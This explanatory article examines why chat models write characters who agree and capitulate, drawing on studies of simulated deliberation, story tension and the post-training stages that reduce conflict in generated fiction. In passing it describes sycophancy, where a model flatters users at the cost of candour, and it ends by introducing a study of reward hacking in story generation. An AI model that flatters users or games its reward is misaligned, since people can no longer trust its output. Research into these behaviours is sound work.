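# Why language models write characters who agree, and how prompts change the disagreement they portray

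## What does it mean for written characters to default to agreement?

Written characters default to agreement when a user tells a language model who the speakers are and what divides them, and the model adds concessions and reconciliation that the user never requested. People use these models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to write conversations among several speakers, such as story dialogue, simulated discussions that stand in for groups of survey respondents, and disputes for testing mediation software. The speakers tend to agree too much. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports more consensus among simulated speakers than in the human groups whose deliberations they replayed. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same in four-person discussions of subjects such as euthanasia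 and astrology.

### From base model to chat model

Language models are first pretrained to continue documents from a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant and only extends the text it receives. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Base models can also write characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of each character. In its example, a passage completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, and David, who secretly wants the job himself, gives her a lukewarm one. The passage contains a hidden motive and a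 betrayal without a reconciliation, though one chosen passage cannot establish that base models write more conflict than other models.

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model that developers have trained further, after pretraining, to follow instructions and act as an assistant. This further training, called post-training, mainly uses dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjusts how the model writes the assistant's side. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes the user as talking to a character, "the Assistant", in a story that the AI generates. If that is right, when a user asks for a scene with four siblings, the siblings are characters inside a reply that is itself in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues, who wrote the account, are unsure how complete it is.

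Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses and is usually the first step after pretraining. According to Lambert, SFT keeps the prediction objective of pretraining but uses requests paired with good answers as data, and developers train the model to predict only the answers. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of which came from other chat models. A way of writing dialogue can therefore pass from one generation of chat models to the next through the examples alone.

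Preference optimisation trains a model toward responses that people choose over alternatives, or that a model of their choices ranks higher. Lambert points out that SFT updates a model token by token (a token is a word or part of one), while preference methods work on complete responses. A written scene is therefore judged on its ending as well as its dialogue. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on human choices between responses so that it can score new ones. They then adjust the chat model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chat model on the comparisons themselves. Lambert credits RLHF with the warm and engaging manner that users have come to expect. *Large Language Models* (2026),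 an overview for engineers, notes that the people who make the comparisons come from a narrow population.

Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. No program can check whether a family quarrel is believable, so this training probably affects fiction only indirectly. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three open models, OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B, through their checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. The order of the training stages varies between models. OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO and ended with a further alignment stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the release of every stage and dataset of the OLMo 3 family, including a variant that goes straight from the base model to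 reinforcement learning. Such releases let researchers give the same story request to each checkpoint and see where the writing changes. Outsiders cannot do this with the leading commercial models, which, Lambert writes, go through many rounds of training whose full details remain unpublished.

### Two ways to produce a conversation

In one-pass generation, the model writes every speaker's lines in a single response, as it does when someone asks a chatbot for a scene. In turn-by-turn generation, the model writes one message at a time, with the earlier messages as input.

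In *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!*, Penzo, Guerini and colleagues (2026) had four small chat models write arguments both in one pass and turn by turn. Each argument was supposed to have 15 messages and four to six speakers, with a set number for and against a statement on a divisive topic. Qwen2.5 met all the requirements in 20% of its one-pass conversations and 78% of its turn-by-turn ones; for Llama 3.1 the shares were 15% and 67%. The hardest requirements were the number of speakers and the side each one took. Among conversations that complied, two human raters found neither method better in every respect. So a one-pass scene can read as naturally as a turn-by-turn one, but it is more likely to get the number of speakers or their sides wrong.

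A single model wrote every speaker's lines in both of those methods. Turn-by-turn generation can also use role-playing agents, which are model instances each told to speak as one particular person. Chuang and colleagues gave each agent the demographic profile, opening opinion and reasons of one real participant. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) gave two instances of one model opposing personas and a choice between two options, then let them argue for ten rounds. Each instance stated its choice at the end of every message, but the researchers removed it before passing the message on, so only the arguments carried over. Separate instances have separate instructions but are still copies of the same model. A role-playing agent may also gradually lose its assigned traits or views, a failure known as persona drift.

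### Four things that "consensus" can mean

A stance is a speaker's position for or against a stated proposition, and convergence is the shrinking of the spread of stances in a group during a conversation. Chuang and colleagues measured it in 697 groups of four people. Each person privately rated a proposition from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree), discussed it with the other three in turn, and rated it again. The measure is the change in the standard deviation, which expresses how far a group's ratings lie from their average:

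ΔSD = SD(final ratings) − SD(initial ratings)

A negative value means convergence. In the groups held back for testing, the average was −0.10 for humans and −0.34 for the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agents standing in for them. (Chuang and colleagues call this their "base model", but it is a chat model that has been through post-training.) People who talk to each other do converge somewhat, but the simulation exaggerates how much.

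Other studies use a looser measure of agreement, similarity of meaning. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) scored the similarity of the agents' final positions and found an average of 0.88 after three rounds, although nobody had told the agents to seek consensus. Such a score is a weaker sign of agreement than a rating, because a statement for a proposal and one against it share a subject and most of their vocabulary.

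Characters can converge without being polite or reaching a settlement. Two engineers can trade insults over whether a bridge is safe until the one who thought it was safe sees photographs of a crack and changes their mind, and the meeting can still end without a decision.

Politeness is a matter of tone, so polite people can still disagree. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) includes a polite conversation between "a Pepsi man through and through" and a man who has drunk Coca-Cola all his life, in which neither changes his mind. Their agreement score stays at 1 throughout, compared with 5 for a pair who both love beaches.

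A plot resolves when the question that drives it is answered, and this can happen without the characters agreeing. Two enemy commanders who sign a ceasefire because both have run out of ammunition have resolved their plot, even if they curse each other and neither has changed his opinion of the other. The theory of dialogue has long separated settling a conflict from changing minds. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) draws on a typology by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe in which persuasion and negotiation are different types of dialogue. In its debates, a speaker wins when the opponent concedes the original claim, which a negotiation doesn't require. The simulated disputes between a buyer and a seller in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) end when one side accepts an offer or walks away, and a seller can grant a refund while still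 thinking the buyer is a liar. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), in which agents plan a group trip, counts how often the group reaches consensus and, separately, how many members end up with a satisfaction score of 4 or less out of 10. Fiction writers also face the problem of premature resolution, in which a story or scene settles its conflict before the material calls for it.

Capitulation is a speaker giving up a stance without a reason that the scene makes believable. It can even leave a group more divided. Suppose three of four jurors want to convict, and after an hour of shouting one of the three switches sides for no reason. The jury is now split two against two. Chuang and colleagues describe a participant who still distrusted the mainstream news after three rounds. The agent playing this person announced "a change of heart" and moved from 1 to 6 on the scale. It cited fact-checkers and diverse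 perspectives, which does little to answer the participant's complaint that billionaires own the news.

Deciding whether a reason is believable takes judgement, and some changes of mind are justified. In the study of replayed deliberations, discussing a logic puzzle with cards raised the accuracy of one type of agent from 11% to 85%. These agents were converging on the right answer, although they still misrepresented human groups that failed to find it. A quarrel can also end without either side giving in. *CC-Mediation* (2026) instructs its speakers that under pressure they may drop the topic but must never give up their position.

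### The siblings and the house

The scene below is an invented example, not recorded model output. Four siblings meet to decide whether to sell their late mother's house. Ruth has debts and wants a quick sale. Nora lives abroad, missed the funeral and wants her share. Peter wants to keep the house and rent it out. Daniel gave up his job to nurse their mother there and has nowhere else to live. A harmonious draft might read as follows.

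| Line | Draft | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I think it's time we talked about selling," Ruth says gently. | The tone is polite and remains so. |
| 2 | "I understand," says Daniel, "but this is my home." | He states his stance without heat. |
| 3 | "You did so much for Mum," Nora tells him. | The missed funeral goes unmentioned. |
| 4 | "We could keep it and let it," says Peter. | The stances are at their widest. |
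| 5 | "I just don't want to lose any of you over a house," says Ruth. | She offers a sentiment and no terms. |
| 6 | "You're right. I've been holding on to the past. Let's sell." Daniel smiles. | Daniel capitulates. |
| 7 | "If Daniel can let go, so can I," says Peter. | The stances converge. |
| 8 | "Then we're all agreed," says Nora. | Convergence is complete. |
| 9 | "I'll ring the estate agent on Monday," says Ruth. | The plot resolves. |

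If the proposition is that the family should sell, Ruth might start at 6 on the six-point scale, Nora at 5, Peter at 2 and Daniel at 1, a standard deviation of about 2.1. If they finish at 6, 6, 5 and 5, the standard deviation is 0.5 and ΔSD is about −1.6. The main problem is line 6, because Daniel has learned nothing in the first five lines about where he will live. If Ruth had offered him enough of the proceeds to buy a flat, the same words would be a change of mind with a reason. He might instead have signed because the other three threatened to go to court, while still believing that they were robbing him. The plot would then have resolved without his stance changing. The resolution in line 9 is also premature, since Ruth's debts and Nora's absence have played no part in the argument.

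### Agreement with a character and agreement with the user

In line 6, one character agrees with another. This differs from sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or candour. Sycophancy can occur with or without agreeable characters. If a user asks for a feud that ends in court and receives the draft above, the siblings are agreeable but the model has ignored the request. Another user might get a feud that stays hostile to the end, while the model flatters them by calling a weak script a masterpiece.

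The separation is less clean when role-playing agents talk to each other. The standard chat format has a system message, a user and an assistant, so a developer may well pass one agent's words to another as the user's message. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) calls it sycophancy when debating agents give way to one another. Some evidence also suggests that post-training affects text outside the Assistant's own voice. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. In one version, the chat model wrote the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave each outcome about even odds. A coin flip is very different from a family quarrel, but the result makes it reasonable to ask whether an assistant's dispositions affect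 the characters it writes.

There are three possible explanations for the siblings' harmony, and more than one may be true. First, the examples or preferences used at some stage of post-training may favour harmonious writing, which the model then learns to produce. Second, a chat model may acquire a general habit of agreeing with its users and extend it to its characters. Third, the siblings may agree because one model writes all the parts, so Ruth and Daniel draw on the same knowledge and opinions, and neither has a separate interest to defend.

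## Does generated fiction contain less conflict, and at which stage of training is it lost?

Stories by chat models end badly less often than human fiction and reveal their endings sooner. OLMo 32B, an openly documented model, also wrote far fewer angry sentences after post-training than before. When it continued stories from *The New Yorker*, most of the drop came at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although a change in the prompt caused part of it. When it continued amateur stories from a self-publishing website, the largest drop came at direct preference optimisation (DPO). These measurements cover endings, surprise and anger, which are related to disagreement between characters but distinct from it.

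### Fewer stories that end badly

The early evidence comes from film plots. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected Wikipedia synopses of 819 recent English-language films, leaving out the best-known ones. They changed names and other identifying details so that GPT-4 could not simply recall the plots, then had it write its own synopsis for each film from the genre, title and opening situation. Three annotators with a background in English or story analysis read each of 440 synopses and sorted them into seven arcs according to how the main character's fortunes rise and fall.

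A gradual fall from good fortune to bad accounted for 14.6% of the human film synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's. Plots in which a character falls, recovers and then falls for good made up 9.3% of the human synopses and 1.7% of GPT-4's. A steady rise from hardship to success appeared in only 4.4% of the human synopses but 13.0% of GPT-4's. The most common arc in both sets, in which a character gets into trouble and then gets out of it, accounted for more than half of GPT-4's plots.

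GPT-4 did give its characters problems, but it resolved them faster. Annotators marked the sentence at which each plot reached its major setback and its climax, and both came earlier in GPT-4's synopses than in the human ones. Tian and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often introduced these events briefly and resolved them rapidly, which is consistent with premature resolution. The main characters' emotions were also milder and more positive in GPT-4's plots, and the difference from the films grew after the midpoint. This last result is weaker than the annotators' judgements because GPT-4 described those emotions itself.

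Tian and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as one possible reason for the happy endings. Their comparison cannot test this because it includes one chat model but not its base model. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is several generations old. A story can also end happily for its main character without anyone having agreed.

### How soon a story gives away its ending

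Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, tested newer models with a measure they call 100-Endings. It is based on the idea from literary theory that a tense story keeps its ending hard to guess by withholding information.

The procedure starts a tenth of the way into a story. A chat model, Qwen3-32B, receives the text up to that point and writes an ending for it, a hundred separate times. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each of the hundred endings with the real remainder of the story and decides whether the events overlap. A vague similarity of theme does not count as a match. The share of endings that fail to match is the no-rate at that point in the story:

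no-rate = (generated endings that do not match the real one) ÷ 100

The procedure then moves forward one sentence and repeats these steps until only 1% of the text remains. The story's mean no-rate is the average of the no-rates at all these positions. In the invented scene about the siblings' house, Ruth says in line 5 that she doesn't want to lose anyone over it. Most of the hundred endings written at that point would probably have the family reconciled and the house sold, so the no-rate would be low. If Daniel, who nursed their mother, had instead just produced a will that left him the house, the endings would vary more and the no-rate would rise.

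Sui and colleagues applied the measure to professional stories from *The New Yorker*, amateur stories from *Tell Me a Story* (a collection from guided workshops) and StoryStar (a free self-publishing website), and stories by ten chat models at the top of a creative-writing leaderboard. Besides the mean, they calculated the no-rate over the last fifth of each story and how much of each local peak in the no-rate remained at the lowest of the next ten positions. The last column of the table gives the leaderboard's scores for the same groups.

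| Stories | Mean no-rate | No-rate in the last fifth | Share of each peak that remained | Leaderboard score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% | 78.6 |
| *Tell Me a Story* | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% | 60.9 |
| StoryStar | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% | 45.8 |
| Ten leading chat models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 | 0.329 | 36% | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 16% | 82.9 |
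| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.606 | 0.137 | 15% | 82.0 |

The gap is widest near the end of the story. When at least four fifths of the text has been revealed, about 61 of every 100 guesses about the ending are still wrong for stories from *The New Yorker*, compared with 22 for the ten chat models and 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When something in a professional story makes the ending harder to guess, the share of wrong guesses is still about half as high a few sentences later, while the chat models tend to resolve the uncertainty almost at once.

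The figures reported by Sui and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that language models cannot hold tension. GPT-5.2 matches the workshop stories on the mean and is slightly ahead of them in the last fifth. The ten models do show the weakness on average, but its size varies a good deal between them. It also depends partly on instructions. When Sonnet 4.6 first worked out a detailed plan, including what to withhold from the reader in each scene, its no-rate in the last fifth rose from 0.137 to 0.340. That is still well short of the professional stories, but the model can evidently write less predictable fiction than it does by default.

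The EQ-Bench Creative Writing leaderboard ranks the same stories quite differently. Claude Sonnet 4 scores each story on 22 criteria, such as prose quality and adherence to instructions, and it gave the chat models' stories higher scores than those from *The New Yorker*. Sui and colleagues attribute this to the rubric, which has no criterion for tension and mostly covers things that chat models already do well, such as writing fluently and completing the structure that a prompt asks for. They doubt that adding a criterion for tension would fix the problem, since model judges tend to mistake urgent language and explicitly named emotions for drama. They also cite earlier work in which model judges favoured their own output, and suggest that this bias favours resolved, emotionally flat stories. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on the rubric's contents and hasn't been tested by experiment.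 If similar judgements are used in preference optimisation, they could push models toward early resolution.

The no-rate could be lower for generated fiction even without any difference in tension, because Qwen, the model that guesses the endings, is a chat model, and chat models may share habits. Qwen could predict the ending of a story by Claude simply because it would have finished the story the same way. Sui and colleagues recognise this risk of circularity, and kept Qwen out of the group of models that wrote the stories. They also asked five expert readers to rate six stories for tension. The readers' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the mean no-rate, and agreed with it on 11 of the 15 possible pairs of stories. But the sample was small and all six stories were generated, so the ratings cannot confirm the gap between chat models and *The New Yorker*.

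The other reason is that an ending can be unpredictable without a quarrel. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", one of the *New Yorker* stories in the study, a married man walks a woman home through the snow and looks round her small apartment, and they don't argue about anything. With 91% of the text revealed, 45 of the 100 guesses are still wrong, largely because the two are attracted to each other and might or might not act on it. A story about a bitter feud with an obvious ending would score lower. The study is therefore good evidence that generated fiction resolves its plots too early, but only indirect evidence about characters who agree.

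### What models choose from a menu

A model might write mild stories because it can't manage harsher ones or because it leans toward mild ones. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate preference from skill by having models select the features of a story without writing it. Six commercial chat models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, received a menu of 200 features in random order, divided equally among events, characters, setting and style. In the main condition, each model chose 20 features per run, over 2,880 runs in total.

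The models chose turns of event that the researchers had classed as positive about twice as often (2.06 times) as their share of the menu would predict. This is the study's most direct evidence on harmony, and it matches the happy endings that Tian and colleagues found in GPT-4's film plots. Jung and colleagues treat figures at this level of detail as descriptive and did not formally test them for statistical significance.

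Among the features of characters, the models chose motives about twice as often as features of cultural identity. This shows a preference for characters who want something, but not whether those wants conflict. Characters can be motivated by kindness as easily as by revenge, as when four siblings all want the best for one another.

The models most strongly preferred style, choosing features such as tone and mood 78% more often than events. To test whether they were just avoiding difficult plots, Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the menu with two different instructions. When told to choose what would be easiest to carry out, it picked 22% more events and 11% fewer features of style than when told to choose what would make the best story. Its preference for style was therefore not simply a way of avoiding difficulty. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that what a model picks from a menu may still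 differ from what it writes. Every model in the study had been through post-training, so the results cannot show where the preferences came from.

### One model at four stages of training

To find the stage at which conflict disappears, *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four checkpoints of OLMo 32B: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the final model after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The study used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, all 230 from *Tell Me a Story* and 100 from StoryStar. The researchers cut each story at 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its length, had every checkpoint write the rest five times per cut, and compared the results with the author's own text after the cut.

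A classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories, then gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels. Li and colleagues counted anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as conflict. The table shows the percentage of sentences with any of these four labels.

| Writer of the continuation | *The New Yorker* | *Tell Me a Story* | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 20.0 | 11.2 | 9.9 |
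| Base model | 46.7 | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| After SFT | 10.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| After DPO | 8.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 7.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

In all three collections the final model writes far fewer conflict sentences than the human authors, a little over a third as many for *The New Yorker* and about half as many for the other two, even though it had an explicit instruction to keep the tone of the original. The amount of conflict it writes also varies less with the collection it is continuing. Its averages span 2.5 percentage points, while the human authors' span about 10. A user who gives it the first half of a story full of conflict is therefore likely to get a much calmer second half.

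The stage that removes the most conflict varies by story collection. For *The New Yorker*, SFT accounts for 36 of the 39 points lost between the base model and the final one. For *Tell Me a Story*, it accounts for 4.0 of 6.3 points. StoryStar loses only 1.3 points at SFT, which is within the margin of error for 100 stories, and another 2.6 at DPO. The last stage removes less than one point in every collection, which fits the expectation that training on mathematics and similar tasks has little direct effect on fiction.

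### How much of the drop is due to training?

The drop for *The New Yorker* looks enormous because it is measured from the base model's 46.7%, well above the human authors' 20.0%. The base model overshot the human figure by more than the final model falls short of it. Li and colleagues suggest that emotionally charged genres are over-represented in the web text used for pretraining. If that were the whole explanation, the base model should also produce too much conflict when it continues amateur stories, but there it is within about one point of the human authors.

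The base model's long sentences may explain part of the 39-point gap between it and the final model. Its continuations of *New Yorker* stories average about 498 words in 12 sentences, or roughly 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 for the human authors and 15 for the final model. The classifier gives each sentence a single label, and a very long sentence has more room for an angry word. Li and colleagues adjusted for the number of sentences in a continuation, but this does not correct for sentence length. The 12.3-point gap between the final model and the human authors is therefore a safer measure of the loss.

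The prompt also changes at SFT. The base model received only the story's opening and continued it. The later checkpoints received the opening in a chat, with instructions to act as a fiction writer and continue the story "to its conclusion". An instruction to conclude a story is itself a reason to resolve its conflict, so the difference between the base model and the SFT checkpoint reflects both the training and the change in prompt.

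To separate them, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instruction as plain text before the story. For *The New Yorker*, the combined share of sentences labelled as conflict or as surprise and curiosity fell from 79.0% to 68.9%. Surprise and curiosity rose, so conflict alone must have fallen by more than 10 points. That is over a quarter of the drop at SFT in the main results, and the prompt's wording caused it without any training. In the amateur collections, the instruction barely changed the combined share.

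The SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints can be compared more reliably because all three received the same prompt. Between SFT and the final model, the share of conflict sentences fell by 27% for *The New Yorker* (from 10.6 to 7.7), by 28% for *Tell Me a Story* and by 38% for StoryStar, with most of each fall occurring at the DPO stage. These falls are smaller than the headline figures, but they are the study's best evidence that preference optimisation reduces anger in fiction.

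### Do other models show the same loss?

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from three other families. For these, they covered only the base model and the finished chat model, and reported conflict together with surprise and curiosity. Each cell in the next table gives the combined share of sentences for the base model, then for the chat model, with the human authors' share in brackets. The human figures vary because the comparisons did not all use the same stories.

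| Model | *The New Yorker* | *Tell Me a Story* | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 79.2 → 20.7 (41.0) | 44.9 → 19.5 (26.5) | 33.4 → 17.3 (23.2) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6 → 38.9 (41.0) | 43.8 → 29.1 (25.4) | 30.0 → 28.6 (22.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 → 35.3 (37.2) | 58.4 → 55.9 (25.4) | 57.2 → 55.8 (22.6) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.1 → 32.8 (33.1) | 48.0 → 27.9 (25.4) | 46.9 → 24.9 (22.6) |

The share falls from base model to chat model in every case across the four families, which supports the idea that post-training generally makes fiction calmer, but only OLMo ends up far below the human authors. The other three chat models come within about two points of the human share for *The New Yorker* and remain above it in both amateur collections. Llama hardly changes in the amateur collections, where its share is still more than twice the human one. These three models may also write too little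 conflict and make up the total with surprise and curiosity, but we cannot tell from the combined figures.

### An angry sentence is not an unsettled disagreement

The classifier detects emotion but doesn't track the course of an argument. If Daniel calmly tells his siblings that they will hear from his solicitor, it might well label the sentence neutral. A scene in which Ruth throws a plate at the wall, calls her brother a parasite and bursts into tears contains several angry sentences, even if he then agrees to everything. Disgust at a dirty kitchen would also count as conflict, even if everyone in the family felt it.

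In the continuations of *New Yorker* stories, the anger appears to have been replaced mainly by neutral sentences, which rose from 28.7% in the human text to 45.1% in the final model's. Fear and anxiety were slightly more common than in the human text (10.3% against 8.0%), as were sadness and loss (10.9% against 8.6%), while warmth and affection were slightly less common (5.6% against 6.4%). If the model were filling its stories with reconciliations, one would expect more warmth than in the human text. The figures therefore fit flat narration better than reconciliation, though a story can also describe a reconciliation flatly.

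The classifier makes many mistakes. On sentences it had not seen before, it found about half of those GPT-5.5 had labelled as conflict, and about two thirds of its own conflict labels agreed with GPT-5.5's. Li and colleagues argue that such errors probably make the measured gap between human and generated text smaller than the true one. This holds if the classifier makes the same mistakes on both kinds of text, but it might not, because the researchers adapted it using literary prose and none of the generated continuations.

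In one of the study's examples, a drop in tension coincides with a disagreement that is resolved early. In a story from StoryStar, two creatures that live in the atmosphere debate whether stepping into a human crisis would also help them survive. In the human version, the next step is "First we save an intelligent species from extinction", which leaves much still to happen. The final OLMo model wrote "We save ourselves, and them", which settles the debate in one line. Li and colleagues use this example to illustrate their results, not to show how often this happens. To measure that, readers or a model that can follow a plot would need to record what the characters disagree about at the point where the story was cut, and whether they still disagree about it at the end.

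### Is the model just a better editor?

Li and colleagues consider whether post-training acts like an editor cutting melodrama, removing excess emotion and making the style more consistent. The base model's 46.7% figure for anger gives this reading some support, since few editors would keep that much.

Li and colleagues reply that the final model overshoots the human level and ends up too muted, farther from human emotion than the base model was. Their conflict figures for *The New Yorker* contradict the claim about distance. The base model is 26.7 points above the human authors and the final model is 12.3 points below, so post-training brought the model closer to them. Surprise and curiosity also end up closer to the human level, and only neutral sentences end up slightly farther away. The reply fits the amateur collections better. There, the base model was already close to the human level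 of conflict, and the final model is about 5 points below it.

Their other reply is stronger. Professional editors select and revise the stories in *The New Yorker*, and a fifth of the sentences in them still carry a conflict label. If post-training resembled professional editing, the final model's fiction should be closest to these stories, but in conflict it falls further short of them than of either amateur collection. Because the magazine's editors choose stories as well as correct them, this comparison can't show exactly what editing adds or removes. It does show that polished fiction can contain much more anger than the final model writes.

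The objection is that the model's continuations become calmer whether or not the story calls for it. Calmer stories are not necessarily worse. Li and colleagues make no claim about quality and did not ask readers which continuations they preferred. Some readers may well prefer a family that talks quietly to one that shouts.

### From the stage to the cause

Li and colleagues say their study shows when the change happens in training, but not why. Several causes would produce the same pattern. The people who compare responses may prefer conventional stories, reward models may penalise unusual ones, or the SFT examples may contain so much explanatory prose that its even tone carries over into fiction. The study finds that anger falls at DPO, but does not identify which feature of the preferred responses caused the drop. To find out, researchers would have to train the same base model several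 times with different examples or preferences, which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, got closer to the training data, but they studied repeated words rather than conflict. They collected 20,000 stories by asking four chat models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story with no further instructions. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and just over half featured a lighthouse. This similarity across four developers' models also makes it more likely that one chat model can guess another's endings, which is the problem with the 100-Endings measure.

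They then searched the training data of OLMo 3. "Elias" appears about 2,400 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 per million in contemporary novels and 4 per million in the fiction among OLMo's pretraining documents. In the stories used for post-training it appears 53 times per million words, more often than in the novels but far less often than in the generated stories. Only about 4% of the post-training stories contain any of the eleven words. The share rises from 3.0% of the stories used for SFT to 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

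Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the data cannot explain the habit, and that a small set of examples may have had a disproportionate effect. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the post-training stories, and toward whatever seems safest. The same could apply to harmony. Reconciliation could become a chat model's default even if few training examples contain it, and a peaceful family might be one of the safe options that remain. But Hamilton and Mimno counted names, places and jobs, not quarrels, and they trained no models to test the idea.

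Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the accepted response in each of DPO's comparisons, which leaves a gap in the link to preferences. If 8% of the rejected stories also mentioned Elias or a lighthouse, the comparisons would not train the model to favour such stories. Comparing accepted and rejected stories would be useful for conflict too. If the accepted stories in OLMo's preference data contained fewer unresolved quarrels than the rejected ones, DPO would directly train the model to settle them.

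## Why would preference training reward characters who give in?

Preference training can unintentionally make characters give in more often, because people and reward models judge a scene as a whole. If readers choose a scene for its prose, training also reinforces everything else in it, including a character who gives in for no reason. In the closest experiment, a chat model wrote stories to score well with a reward model of human taste, and a second model identified opponents in the stories who abandoned their position within a single scene. The experiment did not show how common these opponents were or whether the reward caused them.

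### From a choice to a score

Suppose a rater reads two versions of the scene about the siblings' house and picks one, without giving a reason. Developers train a reward model on many thousands of such choices. The usual link between its scores and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the request, y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one and r is the score. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If a reconciliation scores 1.2 and a walkout scores 0.3, the difference is 0.9, and the formula predicts that raters will choose the reconciliation about 71% of the time. Two scenes with equal scores get 50% each. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction.

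Training adjusts the scores to predict the raters' choices as well as possible. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gives the quantity to be minimised as the sum of −log σ(difference) over all pairs, where the difference is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. This pair adds 0.34 to the sum if the rater chose the reconciliation and 1.24 if the rater chose the walkout. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

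Oprea and Bâra point out that raters weigh several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and politeness, while the model learns only which response they chose. One rater might choose the harmonious draft because Daniel's surrender moved them, while another might find the surrender absurd but choose the same draft for its dialogue, and the recorded preference would be the same.

### From a score to a habit

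The next step is to train the chat model on the scores. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning, the chat model writes several responses to one request. Each response's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) ÷ G

G is the number of responses in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. (The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.)

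The table applies this to four invented drafts of the siblings' scene. Their average score is 0.7. The last two columns show the results if a second model detects the capitulation and subtracts 0.5 points from each draft that contains it.

| Draft | Score | Advantage | Score with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel gives in and the four embrace | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
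| Daniel gives in and Ruth thanks him | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| The siblings adjourn without a decision | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| Daniel walks out to ring a solicitor | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.15 |

Without the penalty, both drafts in which Daniel gives in become more likely. The advantage applies to the complete response, so this happens whether they scored well because he gives in or because the dialogue is livelier. Over thousands of requests, the effects on a feature roughly cancel out if it appears equally often in good and bad drafts. But if giving in appears more often in high-scoring drafts than in low-scoring ones, it becomes more common, even if no reader ever liked it for its own sake.

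If Daniel surrenders in all four drafts, his surrender gives none of them an advantage over the others, so the scores don't discourage it. A habit a model picks up from its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples could survive reinforcement learning this way. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no groups or separate scores, but it also compares complete responses, so the same accident could explain why OLMo's fiction lost anger during DPO.

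### Opponents who convert on the spot

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model on human story preferences and examined what it learned to write. They were studying reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without writing better responses, or while writing worse ones. They started with the chat model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which wrote short stories for 12,414 prompts from LitBench, a collection of story preferences. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on those preferences scored the stories. Each of the 200 training steps used 32 prompts with 16 stories per prompt.

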